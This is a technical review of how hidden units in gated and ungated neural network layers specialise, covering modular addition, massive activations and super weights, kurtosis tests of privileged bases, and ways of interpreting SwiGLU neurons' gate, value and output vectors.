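Modular addition is the best-studied task in which training selects units of a recognisable form. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by n. Each possible value of a and of b has its own input coordinate, so a unit's weights form two lists of n values, one for a and one for b. We can write each list as a sum of cosine waves with different frequencies.

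In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that when a layer has at least 4(n − 1) squared units, every solution with the largest possible margin uses a single frequency per unit. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score among the wrong answers, for weights of a fixed total size. Other weights can solve the task perfectly without this pattern, but they have a smaller margin.

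The proof shows that a unit's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term multiplies three amplitudes, two from the input weights and one from the output weights. The total size of the weights limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If a unit divides this total equally between two frequencies, each term is about 35% of what a single frequency would contribute with the whole total, so the unit's contribution falls by about 29%. As with the weight-decay penalty, a product of three factors with a limited sum of squares favours concentration, here on a single frequency.

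The theorem, though, measures the size of the weights by the sum of the cubes of the units' lengths instead of using ordinary weight decay. Splitting a unit into identical copies doesn't change this sum. When Morwani and colleagues trained squared units with a matching penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for almost 100% of the squared amplitude in nearly every unit. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, the figure was around 90%.

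He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, saw the same pattern with ordinary training. They trained 512 ReLU units with AdamW on addition modulo 23. Every unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 available. They also proved that, in squared units, the frequencies within a unit compete during training, and the one with the largest initial amplitude and the best initial match between its input and output waves wins. So a run with different random starting weights would distribute the frequencies differently among the units.

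*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern for a more general version of the task. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a layer of squared units learned the frequencies in sequence, from strongest to weakest, much as the tensor models learned their components.

Training doesn't settle the phases of these units' cosine waves, which determine where the peaks lie. The theorem of Morwani et al. allows any phases as long as the two input phases add up to the output phase. He et al. found that the phases of units sharing a frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. So we can interpret the frequency of such a unit, but its phase is as arbitrary as the rotation angle in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

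A unit may not settle on a frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, analysed a single ReLU unit trained without weight decay on addition modulo a prime n of at least 5. With positive probability over random starting weights, the unit either switches off permanently or keeps growing while it memorises one entry of the addition table. In both cases its weights can end up spread equally over all frequencies. The proofs rely on ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, so they don't carry over to Swish or GELU.

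These papers all use units with a single input projection. A squared unit computes (u_a + v_b)², in which only the cross term 2u_a·v_b combines the two numbers. A bilinear unit whose gate depends on a and whose value depends on b would compute that term directly. Such units would probably behave similarly, but these results don't prove it.

### Specialised neurons in clustered data

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared gated and ungated layers directly. Their data come in clusters, and in each cluster the target depends on a different direction of the input. The network is not given the cluster labels, so it has to infer which cluster an input belongs to and then apply that cluster's rule.

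They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, using Adam and small initial weights. They called a unit specialised if its weight vector had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. In a gated unit, both g and v had to meet this test for the same cluster. In the table, a specialised unit is selective if more than half of its squared activation came from its own cluster. The table covers networks trained on 500,000 examples with 50 clusters, and counts only the active units, which account for 99.9% of the total importance by a measure based on weight lengths.

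| Layer | Active units | Specialised, of active | Selective, of specialised | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,332 | 22% | 99.5% | 0.0305 |
| GELU | 502 | 75% | 65% | 0.0268 |
| ReGLU | 399 | 75% | 99% | 0.0107 |
| SwiGLU | 692 | 40% | 69% | 0.0041 |

Almost no units pass the specialisation test when their weights point in random directions, so these percentages are far above chance. SwiGLU predicts best, with less than half of ReGLU's error, but a smaller share of its units are specialised and fewer of those are selective.

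In a version of the task where each cluster has three predictive directions, 95% of ReGLU's active units were specialised, and all of those were selective. For SwiGLU, 63% of active units were specialised, and 57% of those were selective. In all three of the study's specialisation experiments, ReLU units were more selective than GELU units, and ReGLU units were more selective than SwiGLU units. We would expect this if ReLU's exact zero keeps units inactive on other clusters, while the smooth functions let some activation through.

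The first of the three experiments placed every cluster's centre and predictive direction along input coordinates, which might have helped the units specialise under Adam. The units still specialised in the 50-cluster experiment, where the centres and directions weren't restricted to those axes, so this alignment can't be the main cause.

The gated layers also needed less data. The main comparison was with Recursive Feature Machines, which learn one set of important directions for all inputs. These machines matched the neural networks with one or two clusters but fell behind as the number of clusters grew. The gated networks came closer than the ungated ones to a reference method that fits a separate model to each cluster using the true labels.

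A gated layer has twice as many input weights as an ungated layer of the same width, so the comparison isn't at equal size. Lyu and colleagues found that gating hardly changes the gap between training and test loss, but in the clustered task the gap was much smaller with gating. SwiGLU and ReLU both had low training errors, 0.0016 and 0.0037, but SwiGLU's test error was 0.0041 and ReLU's was 0.0305. The task may favour gating unusually strongly because its answer depends on combining cluster membership with another property of the input.

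Abedsoltan and colleagues prove two theorems, both for ReLU layers only. The first concerns gradient flow from very small weights, on clusters that share one cubic rule and may overlap. Early in training, every unit's weight vector turns towards the plane of a single cluster. Units hardly affect each other at this stage, and gradient flow increases the correlation between each unit's activation and the target. That correlation is a sum of one term per cluster, and directions that mix clusters are unstable. Each unit's cluster is random and independent of the others', so 196 units are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability. The theorem doesn't show that the units are selective, or that they stay specialised until the end of training.

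The second theorem shows that the best-fitting ReLU network of limited weight size learns the clustered task from a number of examples polynomial in the number of clusters. No polynomial number is enough for a Recursive Feature Machine, even if it is given the exact average of the important directions. The proof constructs a network of specialised units to show that a good solution exists, but not that training finds it. The evidence of specialisation in gated layers is therefore experimental.

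### When units should not specialise

There are also settings in which hidden units shouldn't specialise at all. Theorists often study a "teacher" network with random weights that labels data for a "student" network of the same design, and ask whether the student's hidden units learn to line up with the teacher's. Some results concern the best possible student, so they don't depend on the training algorithm.

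Too little data can prevent training from distinguishing individual hidden units. *The committee machine* (2018) analyses a teacher network with two hidden units and finds that below about two examples per input dimension, the best estimates of the two units' weights are identical.

With squared units and normally distributed weights, a student network can learn the teacher's function but not its individual hidden units, however much data it has. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) explains that such a network's output depends on its weight matrix W only through WᵀW, which stays the same when a rotation mixes the hidden units. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) finds that with normally distributed weights, specialisation, in which the student learns the individual units, requires an activation function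 with components of degree higher than two, which ReLU and GELU both have. The analysis doesn't cover gated units, but a SwiGLU unit also has a cubic term, because Swish is approximately z/2 + z²/4 near zero and the unit multiplies it by v·x.

The distribution of the weights matters too. According to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), if every teacher weight is 1 or −1 and the student's prior reflects this, the only ambiguities left are the order and signs of the units, because a general rotation would produce weights with other values. Weight decay doesn't remove the rotations, because it corresponds to assuming normally distributed weights, and that distribution is unchanged by any rotation. This is why it left the angle in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ undecided. A penalty on the weights' absolute values would favour 0° over 45° in that example,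 since the absolute values in each gate vector sum to 1 at 0° and √2 at 45°.

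## What do extreme activations in SwiGLU hidden layers show?

Extreme activations are the most obvious place to look for signs that training concentrates a computation in a few hidden units. In trained language models, a handful of activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and in gated models one to three hidden units can produce them almost alone. Extreme values occur in both the hidden layer and the residual stream it writes to. These have different axes, so evidence that one set is privileged doesn't automatically apply to the other.

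### Massive activations, outlier channels, spikes and super weights

Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the layer's median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations were in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

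Massive activations act as constants that a model needs, and they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their average values, Llama 2 7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero made it infinite.

Outlier channels are residual coordinates that are large on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of them in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none carried a massive activation.

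An activation spike is an extreme value of one unit's product σ(g·x)(v·x) inside the feed-forward layer. The term comes from *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2024).

Yu and colleagues introduced the term "super weight" in 2024 for a single weight whose removal ruins a model's output. It is typically one entry of a hidden unit's output vector in an early layer, so it multiplies that unit's activation. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measured outlying activations at such positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These activations averaged 41 to 52 times the typical size in layers 2, 3 and 21, but only 5 to 10 times in most layers.

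These phenomena are often steps in one process, in which a super weight multiplies an activation spike and the result is a massive activation.

### How one unit writes a spike

If a SwiGLU unit's gate and value projections are both 20 on some token, its activation is about 400, because Swish leaves 20 almost unchanged. On a token where both projections are 0.5, the activation is about 0.16. Doubling the first token's input doubles both projections and raises the activation from about 400 to about 1,600.

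The output vector p determines which residual coordinates receive the spike. If p has an entry of 5 at one coordinate and entries of about 0.01 elsewhere, the unit adds 2,000 to that coordinate and about 4 to each of the others.

Normalization keeps a layer's inputs at roughly the same length, so in practice a projection becomes large because of the input's direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the interaction matrix of each spike coordinate has one eigenvalue λ far larger than the rest. The coordinate's output is approximately λ(s·x)², where s is the corresponding eigenvector and is nearly the same for all spike coordinates. For an input of length √d, this equals λd·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages about λ. An input along s gives λd, which is 4,096λ at Llama 2 7B's width.

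Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the units behind the spikes have nearly parallel g and v. This explains the single large eigenvalue, because a unit's matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue when the two vectors are parallel. Such a unit roughly squares one projection, so its activation has the same sign whenever its gate is open. By contrast, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the large activations of ordinary neurons in Gemma 3 4B came with positive and negative value projections about equally often.

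The first token triggers spikes reliably because of its position. Attention can't look ahead, so the first token attends only to itself, and the attention layer applies the same linear map to it regardless of the text. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, this map turned more than 98% of the vocabulary into spike tokens at the first position.

Mao and colleagues traced a spike to a single hidden unit in Llama-3.2-1B, using random sequences of five tokens. In the input to the second block's feed-forward layer, coordinate 894 was 8.8 on the first token of one sequence and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other tokens. Every other coordinate of the first token was below 2 in absolute value. When coordinate 894 is large, the size of each open unit's contribution depends on one coefficient, which is the product of the unit's gate and value weights at that coordinate and the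 length of its output vector p. Unit 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients over all 8,192 units. Multiplying a unit's value vector v by a positive constant and dividing p by the same constant leaves the layer's output unchanged, and it leaves the coefficient unchanged too because the coefficient includes the length of p.

They then tested whether coordinate 894 controls the spike. They fed the layer random inputs with a few very large values. The output had a massive activation when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences. At −7.5 or below, the massive activation was gone, as expected, because a negative value there closes the gate of unit 1417. The first token's share of attention in the next block fell from 0.89 to 0.46.

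### One unit or a small group?

Among Mao and colleagues' six models, a single unit dominated the spike only in Llama-3.2-1B. Three units shared it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two shared it in each of Llama 2 7B, QwQ-32B, Ministral-3-3B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

Within each model, the units in the group have output vectors of very similar shape. When units in a bilinear layer have parallel output vectors, the layer's function doesn't uniquely determine the individual units. Swish does little to remove this ambiguity on spike tokens, because the gates are wide open and Swish is nearly linear there. The evidence is therefore strong that a small group of units writes the spike, but weaker that each unit in the group has a separate role.

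### Hidden spikes depend partly on a convention

Yang and colleagues ran 512 passages of web text through a range of models and recorded the largest input to each weight matrix. In gated models, the hidden activations, which are the input to the output matrix, had extreme values in some early and late layers. Models without gating also had large values in the residual stream, but their hidden activations were modest. The extreme values occurred on tokens such as the start-of-text marker, a newline or an apostrophe, and the largest occurred only the first time the token appeared.

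This matters for quantization, which stores numbers using fewer bits. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If a single scale covers a spike of 400, each step is about 3.1, and every activation smaller than about 1.6 in magnitude becomes zero. Yang and colleagues ranked weight matrices by how uneven their inputs were across tokens, then compared quantizing the inputs of the top four with quantizing the inputs of four from the middle of the ranking.

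| Model | Original perplexity | Four most uneven | Four in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.37 | 11.77 | 7.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.84 | 15.09 | 6.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.35 | 69.45 | 8.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.85 | 85.83 | 10.94 |

The damage is real, but the size of a hidden spike depends on the arbitrary scale between v and p. Dividing v by 100 and multiplying the output weights p by 100 turns an activation of 400 into 4 and leaves the layer's output unchanged. So a large activation compared with other units on the same token doesn't by itself show that the unit is special.

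Rescaling a unit doesn't change the ratio of its activation on the first token to its activation on other tokens. It can change the size of a super weight, but not the damage from removing it.

### Do spikes require gating?

Gated layers produce large outputs efficiently because their activations grow with the square of the input. But Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in GPT-2, MPT, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, which all have ungated layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training models of about 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with different feed-forward designs.

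| Feed-forward layer | Largest residual activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Ungated GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Linear | 688 | 12.5 |
| None (extra attention layers instead) | 637 | 10.8 |

The ungated GELU model's spikes are nearly as large as the SwiGLU model's. Ungated units have no squaring, but they can write just as much with larger weights. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding of large residual values with modest hidden activations. The linear and attention-only models have smaller spikes, which build up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

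Squaring seems to enlarge spikes inside the hidden layer. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Bug or Feature²* that the squared ReLU amplified large activations in the early layers of a very small GPT model without gating. Clipping the amplified values reduced the harm. Training makes the spike units of gated models much like squared ReLU units, since their g and v are nearly parallel.

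Later layers can also write spikes. *Mind the Spike* (2026) found that in nine models that process both images and text, one feed-forward block wrote between 3,919 and 15,631 to a single residual coordinate of image tokens. The largest value on any image token had been 3 to 165 after the earlier block that creates the text spike.

### The kurtosis test

Massive activations and outlier channels are evidence that the residual stream has a privileged basis. If its axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and be spread across all the coordinates. A vector of length 2,622 in 4,096 dimensions would then have coordinates of typical magnitude 41, and none would be near 2,622.

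The coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah therefore averaged the kurtosis over tokens and checked whether it was well above 3 and fell to 3 after a random rotation.

Kurtosis averaged over tokens doesn't show how many tokens raised it. When one value dwarfs the rest, the kurtosis of a 4,096-dimensional vector is close to 4,096. A single such token among 1,024 raises the average from 3 to about 7, even if the other 1,023 show no sign of special axes. Reporting the median as well would reveal this, because the median would stay near 3. Outlier channels, which are large on many tokens, would raise the median too.

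A high kurtosis in the residual stream is also weak evidence about the hidden layer. Elementwise multiplication fixes the hidden axes, but it does not constrain the direction of p. Rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream would leave unit 1417's spike unchanged but spread the massive activation over thousands of coordinates. So the multiplication can't be why massive activations line up with the residual axes.

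### Adam or normalization?

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first suspected normalization, because the standard version treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and if anything the tails became slightly heavier. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. The loss didn't get worse, and the kurtosis of the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3.

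In one of these models, every layer shared the same rotation, and the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated axes, where the layers did their computation. In another, each read and write had its own rotation, and the tails nearly vanished everywhere. So the extreme values seem to depend on many layers working in the same axes. This fits the Adam explanation, but these experiments didn't change the optimizer.

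In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence, in a small model, that Adam causes the privileged basis. Park and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence at a larger scale. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid privileged axes, and it lacked the usual outliers.

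*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), the source for this account of Park and colleagues' work, also examines how Adam keeps these coordinates large. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and no gating, the raw gradient's push to maintain the large coordinates was about a hundredth as strong as the pull of weight decay, but after Adam's rescaling the push was stronger. Three versions of this model with different random seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common. So training, rather than the architecture, determines which coordinates become large, and it does so within about the first 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

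The evidence from Muon, the rotation-equivariant optimizer, is less clear. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) with either Adam or Muon. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. These models were distilled for particular tasks, so this is a weak test of how outliers arise during pretraining.

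Normalization and weight decay both affect the size of the largest activation. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalization at each block's output, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 without harming perplexity. Replacing normalization with a bounded elementwise function reduced it to 153. Removing weight decay raised it to 12,275.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a vector's size is separate from its alignment with the axes. Normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so a huge vector at the first token would have much the same effect in any direction. In support of this, McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient at the token depended on the overall size of its vector, not on any particular coordinate.

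We could separate the explanations by training two models that differ only in their optimizer, one with Adam and one with an optimizer that treats all directions alike. We would then measure the kurtosis of the first token's residual vector and its length, which rotation doesn't change. If the second model's vector were equally long but had a kurtosis near 3, normalization and attention would explain the size and Adam would explain the alignment. If the vector were short and had a kurtosis near 3, Adam would explain both. If the kurtosis stayed high, something other than Adam would have to single out the axes. Caples and Neuhaus reported the kurtosis but not the lengths.

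### What the test would measure in the hidden layer

High kurtosis is much less informative in a gated hidden layer, because multiplication produces it even without training. In a bilinear layer with random weights, the gate and value projections are independent and normally distributed, so the kurtosis of their product across units is 3 × 3 = 9. A ReLU on the gate sets half of the units to zero, which doubles the kurtosis to 18. A random rotation of the hidden vector would bring both numbers down to about 3, so an untrained layer would pass the test.

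The result also depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit's activation. A fair test would scale every p to length 1, leave out spike tokens, and compare the trained layer with an untrained one and with a rotated copy of itself. This would show whether training makes single units' activations sparser than the multiplication alone makes them. Repeating the test with different optimizers would show whether Adam contributes.

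Spikes show that trained models use particular hidden axes for at least one job. If the hidden axes were arbitrary, we would expect the computation behind a massive activation to be spread over many units, but in Llama-3.2-1B one unit does almost all of it. That unit is also easy to interpret, since it responds to the first token. But it is one of 8,192 units in its layer, and its output is nearly constant, so it tells us little about how the layer represents the content of a text.

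Ordinary features may be arranged differently from extreme activations. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers with gated layers on modular addition and measured how strongly their hidden activations concentrated on particular frequencies. With a Swish gate, the concentration was 0.17 for single neurons but 0.48 for the direction along which the hidden activations varied most. A GELU gate gave almost identical results. Networks with one hidden layer often learn one frequency per unit on this task, but in these transformers the frequencies were clearer in a direction that mixed many units.

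## How should the gate and value weights of one neuron be read?

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. This works reasonably well for a ReLU neuron, but a gated neuron can have large activations of either sign, and which sign counts as positive is arbitrary. A list of its largest positive activations can therefore leave out half of its strong effects. It will usually also miss what the neuron does when its gate is slightly negative.

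### Four sign combinations

The gate projection g·x and the value projection v·x can each be positive or negative. These are the activations of a SwiGLU neuron for one example of each combination:

| g·x | v·x | Activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | adds a lot of p |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts a lot of p |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little p |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little p |

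The neuron adds p when the two projections have the same sign and subtracts it when they have opposite signs. When the gate projection is negative, the activation is at most 0.28|v·x| in magnitude for Swish and 0.17|v·x| for GELU, and it approaches zero as the gate projection becomes strongly negative.

Since the activation's sign depends on a convention, it is safer to describe a neuron by what it writes (p or −p).

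Gerstner and Schütze (2026) released *GLUScope*, a tool that treats the four combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and recorded how often each combination occurred in every neuron, along with the 16 most extreme examples of each.

### Classes of neuron

We can also learn about what a neuron does from its weights alone. If p points the same way as v, an open neuron amplifies the input's component along v, whether that component is positive or negative. If p points the opposite way, the neuron shrinks the component. Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons into six classes using the cosine between v and p and the absolute cosine between g and p. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5.

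| Cosine between v and p | g clearly aligned with p or −p | g not clearly aligned with p |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| In between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Suppose v and p both represent the prediction that the next word is "review", and g represents the expectation of a verb. This is a conditional enrichment neuron, which strengthens the residual stream's existing evidence for or against "review" when a verb is expected. Reversing p would make it a conditional depletion neuron, which weakens that evidence under the same condition.

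In an enrichment or depletion neuron, g typically lies along the same line as v and p, so the neuron reads and writes a single direction. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on v. The neuron that promotes "when" in OLMo-7B is an example. Its gate opens if "when" is absent from the residual stream, and the amount the neuron adds depends on how strongly time-related words are present. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction different from both directions it reads.

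The classes do not change under the symmetries of a SwiGLU layer, because the cosine between v and p keeps its sign and only the absolute value of the other cosine is used. They are not well defined in a bilinear layer, because we can swap the gate weights g and the value weights v without changing the layer's output.

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with SwiGLU or GeGLU layers, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median cosine between v and p was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.5, so training must link what these neurons read to what they write.

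However, the cosine between v and p is rarely close to 1. Gerstner and Schütze take this to mean that enrichment neurons usually add related information instead of amplifying what is already there, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They suggest that enrichment helps recall facts in the early and middle layers and that depletion removes unneeded information near the end, but they did not test this by removing neurons.

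### A slightly closed gate reverses the class

The class names describe what neurons do when their gates are open. If v and p are the same unit vector and v·x is 2, the neuron adds 5.72 units of that vector when g·x is 3, but subtracts 0.54 units when g·x is −1. So when g·x is slightly negative, an enrichment neuron weakly depletes and a depletion neuron weakly enriches.

This reversed state is common. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found that between 62% and 83% of gate projections were negative on a typical token in the ten gated models it studied. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers were "strengthening", meaning roughly that the cosine between v and p was positive. Gates also tend to be closed more often in these neurons. In one middle layer of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine of v and p and how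 often the gate was open.

Each closed neuron has a small effect, but the effects add up. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured what a gated layer writes along a random direction already present in its input. On average, the layer wrote against the direction by 15% to 46% of the direction's size in the input, although it amplified a fifth to a third of directions. Closed strengthening neurons accounted for at least 59% of this average effect in every gated model.

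To test whether closed gates were the cause, they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting the negative part of Swish to zero. The effect disappeared. The final loss was 0.165 nats higher than after the same training with ordinary Swish, and 0.341 nats higher for Llama-3.2-1B. Models of 51 million parameters trained from scratch did equally well with or without the negative part. So models trained with the negative part come to depend on it, but it isn't clear that they need it. The experiments on Swish's positive tail led to the same conclusion.

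Kong et al. (2026) provide evidence in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that negative inputs to the activation function can carry specific information. Clamping only these negative inputs in a small group of neurons damaged the models' grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

### The "again" neuron

The best worked example of a meaningful closed gate is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, usually written 31.9634. Its output vector p is close to the direction that makes the model predict "again", and both g and v are close to the opposite of that direction, so it is a depletion neuron. Because g and v are similar, the input's projections onto them should have the same sign on most tokens.

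In the GLUScope data, however, the gate projection was positive and the value projection negative on 67.7% of tokens, so the neuron suppressed "again". In the strongest examples, which reached −5.12, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron stops the model from predicting "again" when it should predict one of these similar words.

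When both projections were positive, the largest activation was 3.48 and there was no obvious pattern. The strongest example was the token "door" followed by "often". Cases with a negative gate and a positive value were no easier to interpret.

Both projections were negative on 17.34% of tokens, and the strongest of these examples were clearly about "again", which was often the correct next word, as after "once". The residual stream already favoured "again" on these tokens, which made both projections negative. Swish turned the negative gate projection into a small negative number, and its product with the negative value projection was positive. So this depletion neuron strengthens "again" in the contexts where the word is most likely.

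These activations never exceeded 1.58, so a list of the neuron's top positive activations would consist of examples like "door" and miss the "again" pattern. They are still more than noise around zero. Swish never goes below −0.28, so these activations need a value projection of at least 5.7 in absolute value to reach 1.58.

In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze described the same neuron with v and p negated, so the "again" pattern appeared there with negative activations.

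This is a single neuron from the last layer. Gerstner and Schütze chose it as a case study because its output vector promotes a sharply defined set of words, and they acknowledge that neurons chosen this way may be unrepresentative. The example shows that a closed gate can do something interpretable, but not that this is common.

### Double checking

In all 12 models, the cosine between g and v was close to zero for most neurons. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons in which both vectors seem to detect the same thing, which they call double checking. For example, neuron 28.9766 promotes "well" when both g and v detect that "well" is a likely next word, and its strongest activation was on the "Oh" of "Oh, well".

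A neuron's gate weights g and value weights v can be perpendicular and still both be similar to a third vector. For example, g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with u = (1, 1). Perpendicular weights also make the neuron more selective. If g and v were both (1, 0), the activation would be positive wherever the first coordinate is positive. With the perpendicular weights, it is strongly positive only where both coordinates are positive.

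Gerstner and Schütze propose that this precision explains why so many neurons have nearly perpendicular g and v. This is hard to establish from the angle alone, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. And for any perpendicular g and v of equal length, g+v has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Double checking is therefore a finding only if g+v means something, such as the prediction of a particular word. The case studies support this for a few neurons, but no one seems to have counted how many it holds for.

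### Effective encoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* proposes using the sum and difference of the two vectors to interpret every gated neuron. The derivation starts from the gradient of the activation, which is the direction of input change that raises the activation fastest:

σ′(g·x)(v·x)g + σ(g·x)v.

When the gate is wide open, σ(g·x) is about g·x and σ′(g·x) is about 1, so the gradient is approximately

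(v·x)g + (g·x)v.

The gradient of the activation (g·x)(v·x) with respect to x is (g·x)v + (v·x)g. This is 4(v+g) if both projections are 4, and 4(v−g) if g·x is 4 and v·x is −4. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls v+g and v−g the neuron's positive and negative effective encoders and treats the neuron as two features. In the second case the activation is negative, so it grows in size as the input moves along g−v, the opposite of v−g. One feature therefore detects g+v and writes the output vector p, and the other detects g−v and writes −p.

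We can find the same directions by asking which input of a given length produces the most extreme activation. If g and v have equal lengths, writing a bilinear unit's product as a difference of two squares shows that the most positive activation is along g+v and the most negative is along g−v. If the lengths differ, we have to scale both vectors to length 1 before adding or subtracting.

The length of v is arbitrary in a SwiGLU layer, because multiplying v by 10 and dividing p by 10 gives exactly the same neuron. This rescaling does change the direction of g+v. If g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), g+v points at 45°, halfway between them. After the rescaling, g+v is (1, 10), less than 6° from v, but the input that activates the neuron most strongly is still at 45°. An effective encoder is therefore well defined only after we choose a scale for v, and the natural choice is to make v as long as g.

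When g and v have equal lengths, the effective encoders are good approximations of the inputs the neuron responds to most. They are exact for a bilinear unit, and the error is small for a Swish or GELU gate. If g and v are also perpendicular, the best input is always within 4° of g+v, tilted slightly towards g. In the paper's check of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient directions at high activations roughly matched v+g and v−g, which suggests that g and v have similar lengths in that model.

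The two encoders, g+v and g−v, are perpendicular exactly when g and v have the same length, since (g+v)·(g−v) = |g|² − |v|². The paper instead says that they are nearly perpendicular because g and v are. But if g and v are perpendicular and v is three times as long, the cosine between the encoders is −0.8.

### Where effective encoders mislead

An effective encoder gives the neuron's favourite input but doesn't predict its activation on other inputs. These three inputs have the same projection onto g+v:

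| g·x | v·x | (g+v)·x | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 6 | −16.0 |

A ReLU neuron with g+v as its input vector would have the same activation on all three.

The encoders can also be misleading about what a neuron is sensitive to on a particular token. If g·x is 4 and v·x is 0.5, the gradient of the activation is about 0.5g + 3.9v. The gate is open, so a small change along v affects the activation far more than the same change along g, and the neuron's local reading direction is close to v.

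The effective encoder g+v fails most clearly when the gate is slightly closed. On the tokens where neuron 31.9634 promotes "again", the projections onto g and v are both negative, so the projection onto g+v is negative even though the activation is positive. Judged by the effective encoder, these inputs would be the opposite of what activates the neuron. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) avoids this problem by using the full gradient, averaged over a sample of text, as the neuron's reading direction. If the gate is usually closed, σ(g·x) is negative on average, so v enters this direction with a negative sign.

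*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes negative gate projections as uncommon in most neurons. This is plausible for large activations, which need an open gate and are the only ones the paper covers. The paper suggests that small activations may be just as interpretable but leaves them to later work. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's figures show that negative gate projections are not uncommon across all tokens in the models they measured.

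Neurons that produce massive activations have only one strong feature. Their g and v are nearly parallel, so one of the two encoders almost vanishes once the vectors are scaled to equal length.

### Comparing the readings

In a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer, it makes sense to say that the gate controls when the neuron is strongly active. This doesn't make sense in a bilinear layer, because g and v are interchangeable. In both kinds of layer, the output vector p determines what the neuron writes, while v·x controls the amount and whether the neuron adds or subtracts it. The common reading that the gate determines when the neuron acts and the value determines what it does therefore needs correcting.

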